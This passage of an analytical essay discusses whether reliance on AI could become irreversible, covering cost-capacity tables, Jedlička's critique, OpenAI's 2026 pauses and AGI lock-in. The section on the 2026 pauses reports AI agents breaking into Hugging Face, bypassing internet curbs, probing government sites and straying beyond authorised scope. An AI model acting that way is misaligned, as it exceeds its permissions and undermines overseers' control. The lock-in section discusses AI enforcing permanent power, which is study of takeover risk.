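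A society can preserve a skill without training everyone in it, since a small group of experts can teach others. Unreliable technology may also help. In a simulation by Park and colleagues, periodic AI failures leave human capability 2.7 times as high as it would be without them, because people have to practise when the AI is down. The figure rests on uncertain assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible for any job that people have to keep doing during an outage.

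Governments could also pay for the practice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors, but the government would have to start while the subsidy still looked unnecessary.

### When the cost exceeds the capacity to pay

The argument's conclusion is about a rising reversal cost and society's falling capacity to meet it, meaning the most that society could devote to a reversal. Suppose the cost is 10 today and rises by 5 a year, while capacity is 80 and falls by 2 a year.

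| Year | Reversal cost | Capacity to pay | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| 5 | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 15 | 85 | 50 | −35 |

The curves cross after ten years, and from then on reliance is practically irreversible. People would go on using AI as before, and might discover the problem only when they tried to stop. Barnett similarly thinks governments may recognise a point of no return for restraining AI development only after passing it.

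Reversal can become possible again after the point is crossed. If an emergency in year 11 raised capacity by 14, through borrowing or new legal powers, society could reverse its reliance until year 12. But the shortfall grows by 7 a year, so the same increase in year 15 would leave society 21 short.

The date of the crossing depends on both curves:

| Change to the example | Year in which the curves cross |
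|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Capacity stays at 80 | 14 |
| Cost rises by 2.5 a year instead of 5 | About 16 |
| Both of these changes | 28 |
| Capacity rises by 5 a year | Never |

The last row is a serious problem for the argument, because AI could make society richer, and a rich society could afford to retrain many more people. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect that economies might grow rapidly as people lose influence.

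However, the capacity to reverse reliance on AI depends on money, people who can do or teach the work, and an authority that others will obey. The scarcest of these sets the limit. If a country can afford to retrain a million people a year but has enough teachers for only 50,000, its extra wealth will make little difference at first.

Cost may also stop rising. Once an office has no experienced staff left to lose, another year of AI use adds little to the cost of retraining. If the cost in the example levelled off at 50, the curves would cross only after 15 years, and they would never cross if capacity stayed above 50.

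A society may also become unwilling to reverse its reliance before it becomes unable to. If AI does harm worth 40, going back stops being worthwhile after year 6, although society could still do it until year 10. A society that keeps AI despite the harm may therefore be making a reasonable choice, and has not necessarily lost the ability to go back.

Nobody has measured either curve for a real society. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that delegating decisions to AI does not by itself show that people have permanently lost control, since they may still have the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who claims the loss is permanent has to explain why each of these would fail.

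### Resistance and conflict

The argument so far assumes people would quietly accept their growing dependence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues on this point, arguing that they describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse it. People who lose work or autonomy may form movements, go on strike or elect governments that restrict AI.

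His examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811–12, and the American screenwriters who demanded rules on the use of AI during their 2023 strike. He also notes that the workers AI affects today are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier groups. Warnings about AI could provoke enough opposition to prevent the predicted outcome. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for such a break in society's behaviour caused by the expectation of very advanced AI.

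Countries are also likely to respond differently. Jedlička contrasts the European Union's tradition of employment protection and the Chinese state's control over its economy with the lighter regulation in the United States. Countries that adopt AI more slowly may keep skills that others lose and show that working without AI is still possible.

In the example of the two curves, resistance could slow the rise in cost or preserve capacity, but it could also do the opposite. Jedlička expects that people whose jobs depend on the AI industry might defend it, and he accepts that a government may strengthen the existing order for decades by suppressing an uprising. The Luddites did not stop the mechanisation of textiles.

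Kulveit and colleagues do consider protest, though Jedlička sometimes gives the impression that they don't. They argue that AI could help states predict and suppress it, and that attempts to fix one institution may weaken another. For example, if the state supports people who lose their jobs, it gains economic power over them. They also believe that people can still intervene. Jedlička's critique is therefore strongest against treating gradual disempowerment as the default outcome. It shows that the process could be interrupted in many ways, but not that any of them would work in time.

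### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, says the company kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

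OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* traced it to an agent that got around a restriction on internet access during training. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

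Pausing development is different from withdrawing systems that people already use. The table compares OpenAI's decisions with two withdrawals described earlier.

| Event | What stopped | Reversal involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Part of the training of its latest models | None, because it affected development |
| OpenAI's September pause | Other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Mainly a halt to development, though it also restricted running the models |
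| GPT-6.1 Astra | A planned release | None, because the public did not yet rely on it |
| Anthropic's two newest models, disabled in June | Models already in use | Change to an older model or another supplier |
| The Pentagon's removal of Claude | A supplier already in use | Change of supplier |

None of these events required a society, or even a large organisation, to return to working without AI, so they provide little evidence about whether the two curves have crossed. Barnett's plan for restraining AI development deliberately avoids most of the reversal cost by letting people keep using existing systems that are not catastrophically dangerous.

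The pauses are better evidence about competition. OpenAI, a leading company, stopped some of its work while its rivals continued, so competition does not rule out restraint. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and the August pause was short. Competition clearly matters to other companies' decisions too. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

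On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and international cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies needed to pace development. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for discussing incidents.

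This response fits the claim that states are reluctant to slow down while they compete, but it does not show that the US government was unable to act. The government had made the Pentagon change supplier, and its order in June had led Anthropic to disable two models. There is also no evidence that the government refused to slow AI because it depended on AI for revenue or administration. So far, it seems more unwilling than unable to slow AI.

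### Could AI make institutions last indefinitely?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a much stronger claim. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do, would make it feasible to build an institution that pursued the same goals and values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Human institutions change partly because their members die and their successors want different things. A digital system can be copied exactly, and comparing the copies reveals errors. Suppose each copy of an instruction has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted between checks, and the system restores whichever version most copies share. With three independent copies, the chance that most are corrupted is about 0.03 percent, and with five it is about 0.001 percent. AI systems could consult the original goals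 in new situations and replace any system that had drifted from those goals.

Even if the institution's goals were preserved, rivals or rebels could overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore assume that it has overwhelming economic and military power, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to establish it. AI workers and soldiers could then carry out its orders, so it would not have to depend on people who might refuse.

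In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, William MacAskill (2025) discusses further ways that decisions made this century could have lasting effects. Rulers might live indefinitely, or people might choose the values of the digital beings who succeed them. The first settlers of other star systems might be able to defend those systems against any later arrivals.

These mechanisms differ from switching costs. Users locked in by switching costs can leave if an alternative becomes good enough, if someone pays them to move or if they coordinate. An institution like the one Finnveden and colleagues describe would prevent a change by force, even if the change cost nothing and almost everyone wanted it. It would also repair itself, whereas an old standard lasts only as long as its users find it worth keeping.

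Reliance on AI could still help create such an institution. If a state no longer needed human soldiers, officials or taxpayers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, fewer people could threaten its rulers. But somebody would also have to gain enough power to exclude every rival, and build AI that reliably kept to its goals over very long periods. Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that this is feasible, not that it is likely. Even a high cost of retraining an insurer's staff has almost no bearing on whether such an institution emerges.
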